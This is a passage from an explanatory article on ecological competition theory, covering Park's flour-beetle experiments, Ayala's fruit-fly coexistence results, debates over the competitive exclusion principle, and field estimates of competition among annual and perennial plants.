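| 24°C, 30% humidity | 3 | 26 | 0% | 100% |

In dry flour, *T. confusum* won at least 87% of the cultures at every temperature. In damp flour, *T. castaneum* won all of them at 34°C, most at 29°C and fewer than a third at 24°C.

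The vials with a single species served as controls. In five of the six climates, each species survived alone for as long as Park watched, between 26 and 62 monthly counts, so climate alone did not eliminate the loser in the mixed vials. In the cold, dry climate, *T. castaneum* could not maintain itself even alone, so its disappearance from the mixed vials there is not evidence of competition.

The single-species controls did not reliably predict the winner. At 24°C and 70% humidity, *T. castaneum* averaged 45 beetles alone against 28 for *T. confusum*, yet it lost 71% of the contests. At 34°C and 70% humidity, the two did about equally well alone, but *T. castaneum* won every contest. This is expected from the invasion criterion, because the outcome depends on the competition coefficients as well as the carrying capacities.

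In the four climates between the hot, wet extreme and the cold, dry one, vials that Park had set up identically ended with different winners, although one species still died out every time. In 1956, Park and the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott proposed treating survival as a chance event, "though not a 50-50 event", with a probability that depends on the climate. The probability that *T. castaneum* survives is then one in hot, damp flour and zero in cold, dry flour, though these probabilities describe the results without explaining them.

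### Beetles that eat each other's young

Larvae and adults of both species eat eggs, and adults also eat pupae, whether of their own species or the other. Edmunds and colleagues note that researchers did not fully recognize this as the main way the two species affect each other until 1970. The beetles also release chemicals that build up in the flour. According to Pointer, Gage and Spurgin (2021), in *Tribolium beetles as a model system in evolution and ecology*, females lay fewer eggs in flour with high levels of these secretions.

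A beetle that eats a rival's pupa competes by interference, because extra flour cannot undo the harm as it could in exploitative competition. Exploitation of a single shared food cannot produce founder control, because it makes the product of α12 and α21 exactly 1. Founder control requires α12 to exceed K1/K2 and α21 to exceed K2/K1, so the product of α12 and α21 must be greater than 1. It therefore requires some harm to the rival beyond the loss of food.

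Park's last competition experiment, which he published with Patrick Leslie and David Mertz in 1968, makes it possible to check this. They used one strain of each species at 29°C and 70% humidity. They started the vials with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 adults of each species, in all 25 combinations, and counted the adults every 30 days for 960 days. To interpret the counts they used a model that Leslie had developed with John Gower in the 1950s. Without its chance element, the model is

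N1 next month = λ1N1/(1 + a1N1 + b1N2)

with a matching equation for species 2. Here λ1 is the factor by which species 1 multiplies each month when both species are rare, a1 measures crowding by its own kind and b1 measures harm from the other species. Growth stops along two straight lines, as in the competition equations, so the values convert directly. K1 is (λ1 − 1)/a1, and α12 is b1/a1.

*In Population Dynamics, It's a Dogma Eat Dogma World* (Cipra, 2003) lists the values that Park's group used. The carrying capacities were 89 adults for *T. castaneum* (species 1) and 166 for *T. confusum* (species 2), with an α12 of 1.15 and an α21 of 10.4. One adult *T. castaneum* therefore held back *T. confusum* as much as about ten adult *T. confusum* did. The product of the coefficients is 12, far above the 1 that competition for a single food would give.

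Neither species meets the invasion criterion. A few *T. castaneum* arriving among 166 *T. confusum* face the equivalent of 192 of their own kind, more than twice their carrying capacity. A few *T. confusum* arriving among 89 *T. castaneum* face the equivalent of about 930 of theirs. *T. castaneum* does far more damage per beetle, but it cannot invade because *T. confusum* reaches larger numbers and each one affects *T. castaneum* slightly more than another *T. castaneum* would.

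Once one species in a vial is numerous enough relative to the other, it eats so many of the other's eggs and pupae that the other cannot replace its dead. As the losing species shrinks, it eats fewer of the winner's young, and the winner's advantage grows. The numbers needed to win depend on the strains. With these values and no random variation, *T. castaneum* dies out if the vial starts with 4 *T. castaneum* and 32 *T. confusum*, but *T. confusum* dies out if it starts with 5 and 31.

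One species died out in 24 of the 25 vials, and the model correctly identified which one each time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Park's group estimated the model's parameters from the same kind of counts they were explaining. Still, six fitted parameters accounted for all 24 outcomes from very different starting numbers. Testing founder control requires varying those numbers widely, which this experiment did and Gause's tubes and the 1954 vials did not.

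### Luck near the dividing line

Founder control explains why the winner can depend on the starting numbers, but not why identical starts gave different winners, since the equations always give the same result from the same numbers. Ecologists added chance to the models to explain the different outcomes.

In a small population, births and deaths do not follow averages. One female may die early, or a batch of eggs may lie where the larvae are thickest. A few such accidents can change which species wins if the vial starts close to the dividing line between the two outcomes, but not if it starts far away. On this account, the climate determines how far the line lies from equal numbers. In hot, damp flour, Park's starting mixture was far over on the side where *T. castaneum* wins, while in the middle climates it was close enough to the line for chance to decide the winner.

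Leslie and Gower had already run a model of this kind on an early computer in 1958, in *The Properties of a Stochastic Model for Two Competing Species*. Park's group used the model to simulate competition starting with 4 *T. castaneum* and 32 *T. confusum*. *T. castaneum* always loses from these numbers if chance plays no part, but it died out in only about a third of 60 simulated runs that included chance.

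*Determinism vs. stochasticity in competitive flour beetle communities* (2024) points out that chance here is mostly a name for unmeasured causes. In *Initial abundance and stochasticity influence competitive outcome in communities*, Dallas, Melbourne and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these causes using 768 small populations of the two beetles, with between 0 and 256 adults of each species. They let the adults lay eggs for 24 hours, removed the adults, and counted the offspring five weeks later. They then fitted eight models that included different kinds of chance. The model with only random variation in births and deaths fitted far worse than the rest. Including small differences between vials improved the fit a great deal, and so did including random variation in the sex ratio, which matters when a population starts with two beetles that may both be male. Including lasting differences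 between individual beetles improved the fit almost not at all.

Unlike the 1968 values, their estimates imply stable coexistence when chance is left out, because each species held back its own growth more than its rival's. The experimental design may explain the difference. Adults that leave after a day eat some eggs but never meet a pupa, so much of the interference that Park's beetles suffered was missing. Even so, when the team simulated 1,000 generations with chance included, long-term coexistence was rare and the winner varied from run to run.

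Chance can also reverse the outcome of a contest without founder control if there are few enough founders. *Fragmented micro-growth habitats present opportunities for alternative competitive outcomes* (2024) describes simulations of *Pseudomonas putida* and *Pseudomonas veronii*, the two bacteria in the Abreu group's fluctuation experiment, growing in tiny droplets. *P. veronii* usually loses on the simulated food, but it dominated some droplets that started with three cells of each species, because individual cells differ in how they grow. This almost never happened with 100 cells of each. Different winners in repeated contests alone therefore do not prove founder control.

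### Luck or genes

The geneticist I. Michael Lerner and his colleagues offered a different explanation in the early 1960s. A few founding beetles carry only part of the genetic variation in the stock they come from. If one vial receives unusually strong competitors of one species, that species wins there, and the other species may win in the next vial. On this view, the result is settled when the experimenter picks the founding beetles.

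The idea is plausible because genes affect competitive ability in these beetles. By 1964 Park, Leslie and Mertz had tested eight genetic strains and found that they competed differently. It was still unclear whether small samples from one stock differed enough to change which species won.

If they do, the descendants of winners should win more often than other beetles. Park and Monte Lloyd tested this in 1955, and Pointer and colleagues report that populations that had won before did not win more often.

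In 1976, Mertz, Cawthon and Park designed a sharper test that used the size of the founding population. A large sample carries nearly all the genetic variety of the stock, so if Lerner was right, vials with many founders should start out genetically alike and all have the same winner. If chance during the competition decides the winner, large founding populations can still go either way, as long as the starting proportions of the two species are near the dividing line. Griesemer reports that each species won some of the contests with both large and small founding populations, as the chance explanation predicts. Genes may still matter when there are very few founders, since Pointer and colleagues cite later work in which inbreeding in small founding groups weakened their competitive ability.

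Dallas and colleagues also concluded that founder genetics had little effect, partly because all their beetles came from the same stocks. That argument is weak on its own, since Lerner's hypothesis concerns chance genetic differences between samples from the same stock. Their beetles were probably also inbred after many generations in the laboratory, leaving little genetic variation to sample. The 1976 experiment is better evidence.

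Griesemer saw a larger problem with how Park had inferred competition from the fact that one species always died out when he put the two together. If Park had overlooked a cause as important as the founders' genes, Griesemer argued, that cause might have been responsible for the extinctions as well as for which species won. This seems too pessimistic about Park's main result. Beetles from the same stocks survived for years on their own in five of the six climates, and differences between samples can at most explain which species died out. They cannot easily explain why one did so in every mixed vial.

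### The vial in which both species survived

The 25th vial of the 1968 experiment started with 4 *T. castaneum* and 32 *T. confusum*, and both species were still there when the experiment ended after 960 days, more than 30 generations. *T. castaneum* seemed about to vanish by day 270, when fewer than ten adults remained beside more than a hundred *T. confusum*. It then held steady at 10 to 21 adults for nearly a year while *T. confusum* declined to 55. Both species then increased sharply, with peaks on days 720 and 870. Leslie, Park and Mertz found this "rather difficult to interpret" and suggested that they were watching a very slow exclusion.

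Park had long been open to exceptions to the rule against coexistence, writing in 1957 that it ran "the risk of becoming dogma". Edmunds and colleagues proposed, 35 years after the experiment, that this vial might have been an exception.

Leslie and Gower's model treats all adults of a species alike and leaves out the younger stages. Edmunds and colleagues built a model that follows larvae, pupae and adults of both species in two-week steps, with twelve coefficients for who eats whom. They kept most of the coefficients fixed and raised the rate at which the larvae of each species eat the other's eggs. At a low rate both species persist. At a higher rate *T. castaneum* always wins, and at a still higher rate there is founder control, with a narrow, unusual zone between these last two outcomes. So far this is roughly what the simple equations would give as two species do each other more harm.

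At still higher rates, either species can still exclude the other if it starts with a large enough lead, but from many other starting points both persist, their numbers alternating between two levels every two weeks. A crowd of larvae eats most of the eggs, so there are few larvae in the next two weeks, and more eggs survive. The two species' cycles synchronize, so the eggs and pupae of both are most common when the beetles that would eat them are scarce. Larvae that eat the rival's eggs more readily therefore do less total damage. The simple equations cannot produce this pattern because they do not include life stages.

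It is unclear whether this happened in Park's vial. Edmunds and colleagues chose plausible parameter values instead of fitting them, since Park's group had counted only adults. Their simulated runs closely resemble the real counts, but to get this result they had to place the vial where both species survived in the coexistence zone and two comparison vials just outside it. They speculated that competition between the species had grown slightly stronger in that one vial. Park's group had seen early signs that the *T. confusum* strain had changed, but a change in the strain would have affected the other vials too. According to Cipra, Park's group also tested for a change in the beetles during the long stalemate and found none.

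Slow exclusion requires no such change. The vial started very close to the dividing line, where exclusion takes longest. In the group's simulations from that start, extinction took 1,120 days on average, with a standard deviation of about 350, so it is not unusual that both species were still present on day 960. The model used by Dallas and colleagues also gave long periods of overlap from this starting mixture. The simultaneous surges remain the best argument against slow exclusion, and the experiment ended too soon to settle the question. Edmunds and colleagues planned new experiments with both species to look for the cycle.

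### A two-week head start

Outside the laboratory, competitors rarely arrive together in chosen numbers. One species reaches a sack of grain first and breeds before the other comes. Ecologists call any lasting advantage from arriving first a priority effect. Founder control can produce one, because the early species can build up the numbers it needs to keep its rival out.

Holditch and Smith (2020), in *Priority determines Tribolium competitive outcome in a food-limited environment*, tested the effect of arrival order on Park's two species at 26°C and 55% humidity. They put ten adults of each species into small boxes of bran, flour and yeast. They added both species at the same time in ten boxes, *T. castaneum* two weeks earlier in another ten, and *T. confusum* two weeks earlier in ten more. They counted the adults every month for seven months.

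When the species arrived together, *T. castaneum* became the more numerous. When it came first, it averaged 26 adults against 5.8 for *T. confusum*. When *T. confusum* came first, it averaged 15.2 adults against 8.3, and the late *T. castaneum* barely added to their ten founders. The two-week gap is about half the time an egg needs to become an adult, so the first species had eggs and larvae in the flour before the second had laid any. Those larvae could then eat the second species' eggs.

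The result shows that a short head start can outweigh the advantage one species has when both start on equal terms. It does not establish founder control, however. Holditch and Smith never added fresh food, and *T. castaneum*, which used up the bran faster, collapsed in most of the boxes towards the end. They compared average numbers over seven months, whereas Park's beetles often took well over a year to eliminate a rival. A species that is ahead after seven months on dwindling bran could still lose in flour renewed every month.

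## Ayala's fruit flies and whether the exclusion principle can be tested

Both of Park's beetle species survived together in only one vial, and nobody could explain that result with confidence. An experiment with fruit flies challenged the exclusion principle more seriously. In 1969 the geneticist Francisco Ayala reported in *Nature* that two species had coexisted on one food in laboratory bottles. He titled the paper *Experimental invalidation of the principle of competitive exclusion*.

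Ayala kept *Drosophila serrata* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* in half-pint milk bottles on a layer of wheat and molasses, as he described in *Genetic polymorphism and interspecific competitive ability in Drosophila* (1969). Once a week he counted the adults, moved them to a fresh bottle and added the young flies that had emerged in the older bottles. He threw each bottle away after five weeks, before a second generation could grow up in it.

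At 25°C, Ayala started twelve populations with 300 flies each of *D. pseudoobscura* and *D. serrata*. *D. pseudoobscura* declined in all of them and had disappeared from seven by week 12. At 19°C, *D. serrata* lost. At 23.5°C, both species persisted for many generations. Temperature also determined which of Park's beetle species won, but in his intermediate climates one species still died out each time.

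*Competition Between Species* (Ayala, Gilpin and Ehrenfeld, 1973) lists the numbers from the 23.5°C experiment and from later pairings. AR and CH are two chromosome types of *D. pseudoobscura*, and M11 and RP3 are two strains of a third species, *D. willistoni*. The last column, calculated here from the paper's figures, adds up the share of its own carrying capacity that each species reached in the mixture.

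| Pair | Temperature | Numbers together | Numbers alone | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D. pseudoobscura* AR and *D. serrata* | 23.5°C | 252 and 278 | 664 and 1,251 | 0.60 |
| *D. pseudoobscura* CH and *D. serrata* | 23.5°C | 132 and 549 | 603 and 1,251 | 0.66 |
| *D. pseudoobscura* and *D. willistoni* M11 | 21.5°C | 399 and 657 | 772 and 1,421 | 0.98 |
| *D. pseudoobscura* and *D. willistoni* RP3 | 21.5°C | 581 and 574 | 772 and 1,284 | 1.20 |

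### Why straight lines could not give this balance point

Under the competition equations, the shares N1/K1 and N2/K2 in a stable mixture must add up to more than 1. On the zero-growth line of species 1, N1/K1 + α12N2/K1 = 1. Species 1 passes the invasion criterion only if α12/K1 is smaller than 1/K2. Replacing α12/K1 with the larger 1/K2 raises the total, so N1/K1 + N2/K2 must exceed 1. On a graph, the balance point lies above the straight line joining the two carrying capacities.

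In seven of the eight pairings that Ayala's group had tried by 1973, the balance point lay below that line. For the AR flies, straight zero-growth lines through the observed balance point require an α12 of 1.48 and an α21 of 3.86, with *D. pseudoobscura* as species 1. With these values, the balance point would be unstable (founder control), yet the flies stayed there.

Gause himself published a criticism in *Nature* in 1970. Ranganath and Krishnamurthy (1973), in *Competitive coexistence is not an invalidation but an extension*, argued that Ayala had not waited long enough. In their bottles, *D. neonasuta* always lost to *D. nasuta*, but this took 7 to 27 weeks, depending on the chromosomes of the competing flies. They reasoned that a species only slightly less efficient than its competitor might last much longer.

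A year-long experiment by Ayala and colleagues makes slow exclusion unlikely for at least one pair of species. They started three populations of 1,000 flies in which *D. pseudoobscura* made up 20%, 50% or 80%, and *D. willistoni* M11 made up the rest. The share of *D. pseudoobscura* rose from 20% and fell from 80%, and from about day 90 it fluctuated around 38% in all three populations. Slow exclusion would have pushed the share in the same direction whatever its starting value.

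A stable mixture can still end. Mitchell and Arthur (1991), in *Extinction due to evolution of a competitor*, kept *D. simulans* and *D. funebris* together for many generations. After a long period of apparent stability, *D. funebris* rapidly died out. *D. simulans* had apparently evolved into a stronger competitor. If so, the competition coefficients changed, and the earlier coexistence may have been real.

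### The curved model

Michael Gilpin and Keith Justice offered a better explanation in *Nature* in 1972. They kept the idea of two zero-growth lines but let the lines curve, and Ayala's results then fitted. Ayala joined Gilpin and Joan Ehrenfeld to compare eleven models, of which they preferred this one:

dN1/dt = r1N1(1 − (N1/K1)^θ1 − α12N2/K1)

The equation for species 2 has the same form. The new exponent θ (theta) sets how a species' growth slows as its own numbers rise. If θ is 1, these are the ordinary competition equations. If θ is ½, a species at a quarter of its carrying capacity has already lost half of its growth rate instead of a quarter. Each individual added when the species is rare slows growth more than one added when it is common, so the zero-growth lines curve inward towards the origin of the graph.

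Suppose both species have a carrying capacity of 100, both competition coefficients are 0.7 and θ is ½. Each species can invade, because 100 is more than 70. The value of θ doesn't affect this criterion, since a rare species hardly crowds itself. The two settle at about 46 each, for a sum of shares of 0.92. If the isoclines were straight, they would settle at about 59 each, for a sum of 1.18. An ecologist who counted 46 of each and assumed straight isoclines would calculate coefficients of about 1.17 and wrongly conclude that neither species could invade.

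To test the models, the team put *D. pseudoobscura* and *D. willistoni* M11 together in 19 mixtures. They counted the survivors after a week and then the young that emerged from the same bottle over the next four weeks. For each species, the sum estimates the size a continuous population would have reached one week after starting from that mixture. From 400 flies of each species, for example, *D. willistoni* rose to 591 and *D. pseudoobscura* to 448. From 800 *D. willistoni* and 600 *D. pseudoobscura*, both species declined.

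The ordinary equations explained 88% of the variation in these changes for *D. willistoni* and 84% for *D. pseudoobscura*. The curved model explained 93% and 95%, a modest gain for one extra parameter per species. The models differed much more when the team used the one-week results to predict the balance point of the year-long populations, which held 657 *D. willistoni* and 399 *D. pseudoobscura*. The ordinary equations predicted 237 and 687, and the curved model predicted 616 and 441.

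Two other models did about as well, but one implied that a population would start growing again at very high densities, which is absurd, and the other needed an extra parameter with no clear biological meaning. Models that made only the effect of one species on the other nonlinear barely improved on the ordinary equations, so the nonlinearity lay in how each species limited its own growth.

This is good evidence against straight lines, though it comes from one pair of species. The team also left out an earlier batch of one-week experiments, by a different researcher, because it disagreed with the rest. The sum of shares for this pair, 0.98, is too close to 1 to be evidence against straight lines by itself, so the argument depends on the one-week changes. The one-week experiments also include direct tests of invasion. In one, 100 *D. pseudoobscura* among 1,800 *D. willistoni*, more than the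 latter's carrying capacity, increased to 126. Ayala's results thus contradict the rule about where a balance point can lie, but not the rule that species coexist when each can increase from small numbers.

### Four statements with one name

Ayala's title implied that an experiment with fruit flies could refute the exclusion principle. Whether it could depends on the principle's wording, and ecologists have used the name for at least four different statements.

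Hardin chose the wording "Complete competitors cannot coexist" partly because all four words are ambiguous, which he thought would remind ecologists that they did not yet know the principle's limits. In his fuller version, if two populations do not interbreed, live in the same territory and do the same thing, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the faster one eventually displaces the other. No observation could refute the principle in this form. Hardin made it a claim about the world by adding his axiom of inequality, which holds that one population always does multiply faster. Refuting that claim would take two species that persist together while doing exactly the same thing, and nobody can establish that what they do is exactly the same.

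*Some Mathematical Problems Concerning the Ecological Principle of Competitive Exclusion* (McGehee and Armstrong, 1977) gives another version, that two species "cannot indefinitely occupy the same niche". Grinnell moved towards this wording over time. In 1904 he wrote only that species with similar food habits "are not likely" to stay evenly balanced for long, a claim that enough examples of similar species living side by side would refute. By 1917 he considered it "axiomatic", and so not in need of evidence, that no two species settled in one fauna have precisely the same niche relationships.

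The evidence that would refute the niche version depends on the meaning of "niche", as the philosopher James Justus points out in *Ecological Theory and the Superfluous Niche* (2019). He notes that the British ecologist Charles Elton treated all carnivores that prey on small mammals as occupying one niche. In that sense the principle is plainly false. In 1957 the American ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson defined a species' fundamental niche as the full range of conditions in which it could persist without competitors, and its realized niche as the part it keeps when competitors are present. Two coexisting species with identical fundamental niches would refute the principle, but a researcher would have to compare them on every condition that matters. Realized niches cannot test it, because Hutchinson's definition already assumes that competitors exclude each other wherever their fundamental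 niches overlap.

A third version holds that there can be no more species than limiting resources. It is the easiest to refute, because one persistent community with more species than resources would be enough. It has already been refuted in theory as a general claim. Armstrong and McGehee (1980), in *Competitive Exclusion*, describe two predators living on one prey species. The first predator can hold steady on 100 prey, while the second needs about 110, so at constant numbers the first would win. But the first predator eats in a way that makes the prey population cycle, and the average number of prey over a cycle is above 110, so the second can invade. When the second is alone with the prey, the prey settle at about 110, which is enough for the first to invade. Plankton, in which many species share a few nutrients, are the best-known test of this version in nature.

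The remaining version is a mathematical theorem, and only a mistake in the proof could refute it. Volterra proved in 1928 that if several species depend on a single resource, only one survives, provided that they affect one another only through the resource, their surroundings are uniform and constant, and age does not matter. He also assumed that growth rises linearly with the amount of resource. For a resource that does not breed, such as space or a nutrient, Armstrong and McGehee proved that this last assumption is unnecessary and that the surviving species is the one that can live on the least. They also proved that, with several resources, more species than resources cannot coexist at constant population sizes, but can if the populations fluctuate.

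### The charge of tautology

Critics have argued since at least the 1950s that the principle, especially in its niche version, is empty. The argument has four premises.

1. The principle says that two species with the same niche cannot coexist.
2. Ecologists do not fully measure the niches of two species before bringing them together.
3. If one species dies out, ecologists take that as confirmation. If both persist, they infer that the niches differ.
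4. Any two species differ in some way, so a search for a difference will always succeed.

So no outcome can count against the principle. Hardin described this problem and quoted three British zoologists who had warned in 1952 of "a danger of a circular process". The ecologist Robert Henry Peters made the same criticism in 1976, and in a 1991 book he called the principle tautologous. Justus also quotes a textbook by Eric Pianka that calls it "untestable". The ecologist LaMont Cole, replying to Hardin in *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), saw little justification for believing the principle and feared that a "trite maxim" would lead ecologists to neglect important evidence. Cole added that every finite population eventually dies out through chance. If "cannot coexist" means "cannot coexist forever", the phrase is true of any two species, however different.

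The argument is weakest when ecologists find a difference between two species and assume it explains their coexistence. Two species can differ and still fail to coexist, as in the earlier example with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.9. A difference in niche explains coexistence only if it lets each species recover when rare, and an experimenter can test that by removing the difference. Gause's *P. aurelia* and *P. bursaria* coexisted on bacteria and yeast. If they still coexisted on bacteria alone, the dietary explanation would be wrong.

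Measuring niches beforehand removes the second premise. R&D World's *Study Supports Darwin's Hypothesis on Competition Between Species* describes a microbe experiment in which Jiang's team recorded each species' mouth size as a stand-in for diet, expecting species with similar mouths to exclude each other. Mouth size predicted coexistence less well than how closely the species were related. A defender of the principle could reply that mouth size is a poor measure of the niche, but when researchers choose a measure in advance, the results can at least show that they chose wrongly.

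Hardin defended the principle by comparing it with Newton's first law, that a body moves in a straight line unless a force acts on it. Nobody has observed a body free of all forces, so the law cannot be tested alone. Physicists test it together with the law of gravity and the rest of mechanics, and if a prediction fails they must decide which part to change. The comparison is fair, but in 1960 ecology did not meet the standard it sets. Physicists could calculate forces in advance from the law of gravity, whereas ecologists usually could not calculate in advance how much two niches differed.

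Ayala's experiment came closer to meeting it. The carrying capacities and the equations together limited where the equilibrium could lie, and the flies settled outside those limits. Ayala at first rejected the exclusion principle, while Gilpin and Justice rejected the assumption that the zero-growth lines are straight. The one-week experiments supported Gilpin and Justice, but they could not show whether the flies had the same niche, which nobody had measured. The flies do not contradict the theorem, because they do not meet its conditions. They pass through stages from egg to adult, and they may also harm one another through waste or by interfering with egg-laying.

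Treating the principle as a theorem makes the tautology charge much less damaging, since every theorem follows from its assumptions. Coexistence then shows that at least one assumption fails, and researchers can check the assumptions one at a time. Ecologists have checked the straight-line assumption more than once. *Multi-species coexistence in Lotka-Volterra competitive systems with crowding effects* (2018) adds extra crowding at high densities to the equations and finds that two or more species can then coexist. In Ayala's flies, by contrast, the crowding effect per fly was strongest at low densities.

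Others have defended the principle as a guide to research. The American ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin called it a tautology in 1961 and thought it could serve only as a "rule of ecological procedure" for examining cases of coexistence. Hutchinson considered its logical truth an advantage, because researchers could rely on it while they looked for what allowed species to coexist. Hardin thought ecologists should have to explain every case of apparent coexistence. The British ornithologist David Lack had done so with Galápagos finches. He had dismissed the link between their beaks and their diets as incidental until Gause's work persuaded him that something must be keeping the species from competing.

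The exclusion principle is a less useful guide where competition is weak. Savile (1960), in *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle*, reported that closely related arctic plants with extremely similar requirements often grow together, because the harsh physical environment overrides competition. A botanist who assumed that their niches must differ could spend years looking for a difference that may not exist.

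## Annual plants: measuring competition in the field

Hardin's comparison with physics set a hard standard, requiring ecologists to measure how strongly two species limit each other before predicting which survives. Ecologists can make these measurements outdoors with annual plants. An annual germinates, sets seed and dies within a year, so its seeds are its only contribution to the next generation. It also stays in one place, so ecologists can count its neighbours.

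### From seed counts to a verdict

The ecologist sows small plots with different numbers of each species, so that some plants grow alone, some among their own kind and some among the other species. At the end of the season she counts the seeds on chosen plants and fits a curve to the counts. A common choice for species 1 is

F1 = λ1/(1 + a11N1 + a12N2)

F1 is the number of seeds per plant, and λ1 is the number without neighbours. N1 and N2 are the numbers of neighbours of species 1 and 2, and a11 and a12 are the harm from each neighbour of those species. Leslie and Gower's beetle model has the same form, so the competition coefficient α12 is again a12 divided by a11. Plant ecologists often write a11 and a12 as α11 and α12. One season of sowing at several densities can be enough to estimate these coefficients, whereas Gause had to draw tangents to growth curves to find his.

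The seed counts in this table are invented.

| Neighbours | Seeds per plant, species 1 | Seeds per plant, species 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 |
| 10 of species 1 | 50 | 40 |
| 30 of species 1 | 25 | 24 |
| 10 of species 2 | 67 | 30 |
| 30 of species 2 | 40 | 15 |

Thirty neighbours of its own kind cut the output of species 1 from 100 seeds to 25. The denominator must therefore equal 4, so the 30 neighbours add 3 to it and a11 is 0.1. Thirty neighbours of species 2 cut the output to 40, which makes the denominator 2.5 and a12 0.05. Dividing 0.05 by 0.1 gives an α12 of 0.5. The same steps for species 2 give an α21 of 0.5. Real counts scatter, so the ecologist would fit the curve that comes closest to all of them.

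If one seed in ten becomes a plant the next year and the rest die, a population holds steady when each plant makes ten seeds. Growing alone, species 1 reaches that point at 90 plants and species 2 at 50, so these are the carrying capacities. Each species meets the invasion criterion if its carrying capacity is more than half of the other's. Species 1 meets it easily, since 90 is well above 25, and species 2 meets it narrowly, since 50 is just above 45. The two species therefore coexist stably, at about 87 plants of species 1 and 7 of species 2.

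A small difference in seed production would change that conclusion. If species 2 had averaged 22 seeds instead of 24 among 30 plants of species 1, α21 would be 0.58. Species 2 would then need a carrying capacity above 52 to invade, and it would disappear.

### Ten annuals on a Californian hillside

Levine and HilleRisLambers (2009), in *The importance of niches for the maintenance of species diversity*, used this approach to study what allows many species to coexist on one patch of ground. They worked with ten annuals from rocky outcrops in northern Santa Barbara County, where plant diversity is very high, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Scientists Demonstrate Importance of Niche Differences in Biodiversity*. Neutral theory, a rival to explanations based on niche differences, holds that such species coexist because none has a competitive advantage over the others.

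They looked for patches 15 cm across in which nearly all the neighbours belonged to one species, and counted the live seeds each target plant made at different neighbour densities. The curve above fit the counts better than the alternatives they tried. They also allowed for seeds that stay dormant in the soil. On average, about 23% of seeds germinated in a year, and about 38% of buried seeds survived to the next. A population with those rates holds steady if each seedling makes about three live seeds.

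Next they calculated how fast each species would grow without niche differences, assuming that each harmed its rivals exactly as much as it harmed itself. The resulting growth rates differed by several orders of magnitude, so the species were clearly not equivalent. At those rates, *Salvia columbariae* would make up 99.9% of the community within 15 years, or within 29 years by a second method.

For the field test, they sowed every plot with 15 grams of seed per square metre, divided evenly among the ten species. In the control plots, they sowed the next generation in the proportions the plants had produced. In the other plots, they used the proportions calculated without niche differences. After two generations, Shannon diversity, which rises with the number of species and the evenness of their shares, was a third lower in the plots without niche differences. They also simulated ten identical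 species subject only to chance, and in 100,000 runs diversity almost never fell as far as in either set of plots.

The lower diversity is partly a result of the design, because the model was used to choose what went into those plots. Levine and HilleRisLambers found more independent support in a separate experiment, where they varied how common each species was. Populations grew faster where they were rare, which is necessary for each species to recover from low numbers. The experiments measured all the niche differences together, so they don't show which ones mattered.

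### How often plants hold back their own kind more

Two reviews in 1992 found no sign that plants generally compete more strongly with their own species than with others, although stable coexistence requires it. Adler, Smull and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison with a much larger literature in *Competition and coexistence in plant communities*. Their search returned 5,433 records, but only 39 studies reported usable estimates of competition both within and between species. Many of the others used designs that detect competition without measuring the harm done by each plant. In a replacement series, for example, the total number of plants stays the same while the mixture changes, so each added rival replaces one plant of the target species.

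In 384 of 577 comparisons (67%), plants harmed both their own species and the other, and they harmed their own four to five times as strongly on average. In 93% of the remaining cases, they harmed their own species and helped the other. Cases in which a species helped itself and harmed the other, which would favour founder control, made up about 1%, and nearly all came from greenhouses.

The team had the estimates to calculate niche overlap, ρ (rho), for 136 pairs. In the competition equations, ρ is √(α12α21). It is 1 when two species use a single resource in the same way, and coexistence requires it to be below 1. The average was 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.42), and 77% of the values were below 1. If two species affect each other equally, a ρ of 0.21 lets them coexist unless one has nearly five times the carrying capacity of the other.

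Adler and colleagues report a higher average, 0.85, for 97 pairs of Californian annuals from sowing experiments in which another team varied neighbour densities. At that value, two species that affect each other equally coexist only if their carrying capacities are within about 18% of each other. Experiments in the synthesis averaged 0.37, also well above the overall average, and studies of undisturbed vegetation gave lower values.

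This gap has two possible ecological explanations. Experiments are usually small and short, so they may miss ways of coexisting that depend on patchy ground, varied weather or soil microbes that build up around each species. In mature vegetation, the strongest rivals may already have excluded each other, leaving pairs that compete weakly. The gap could also arise because estimates from undisturbed vegetation are biased.

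### Estimating competition without sowing

Sagebrush matures too slowly for ecologists to sow it in experiments, so they map or count the plants year after year and relate each plant's growth, survival and offspring to its neighbours. They fit the competition equations to time series of animal counts in much the same way. Both methods assume that the model includes whatever else affects the populations. If good soil helps a plant and its rivals, and the model leaves out soil, the rivals can even appear to help the plant.

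*What Have We Learned From Empirical Applications of Modern Coexistence Theory?* (Adler, Detto and colleagues, 2026) describes two more biases. Errors in measuring neighbour density can make plants appear to harm their own species more, and other species less, than they do. Seeds arriving from outside a small plot make a species appear to limit itself more than it does. All of these biases are worse in observational studies, and the last two lower the estimate of ρ. The average of 0.21 is therefore probably too low, though nobody knows by how much.

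Removing a species is a more direct test of competition. It assumes that removal only takes away a competitor, but pulling up plants also disturbs the soil and leaves dead roots behind. Removing all of a species also measures its total effect at its present density, while the equations use the effect per individual.

Ellner, Adler and Levine (2010), in *Coexistence of perennial plants*, built a model of a sagebrush steppe and used it to estimate how much niche differences contribute to coexistence. They trusted the model because it reproduced the observed vegetation reasonably well, a check that Adler and Levine call weak in the 2026 review. A model of this kind had shown surprisingly little competition among the four dominant species. To test that finding, Adler and colleagues (2018), in *Weak interspecific interactions in a sagebrush steppe*, removed all the perennial grasses from some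 plots and the dominant shrub from others. If the species barely compete, removing one should barely affect the rest. The evidence from the experiment conflicted with the evidence from the observations.

Tuck and colleagues (2018) offer a reason to expect such conflicts. Competition has already confined each species to the places where it competes best, so estimates from undisturbed vegetation show strong crowding within species and little between them. When a competitor disappears, a species can spread into places it had been kept out of, and a model fitted to the original arrangement will underestimate that response.

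A much easier method is to infer competition from overlap in diet or habitat. In 1967 Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins proposed estimating α12 by multiplying the two species' shares of each resource, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the squares of species 1's shares. If species 1 takes 80% of its food from leaves and 20% from the ground, and species 2 does the reverse, α12 is 0.32/0.68, or 0.47. The formula assumes that the shared food is scarce, that the species harm each other only by sharing it, and that individuals of both species eat about equal amounts. It therefore overestimates competition between two birds that eat the same superabundant insect, and it can miss competition between birds that fight over nest holes but eat different foods.

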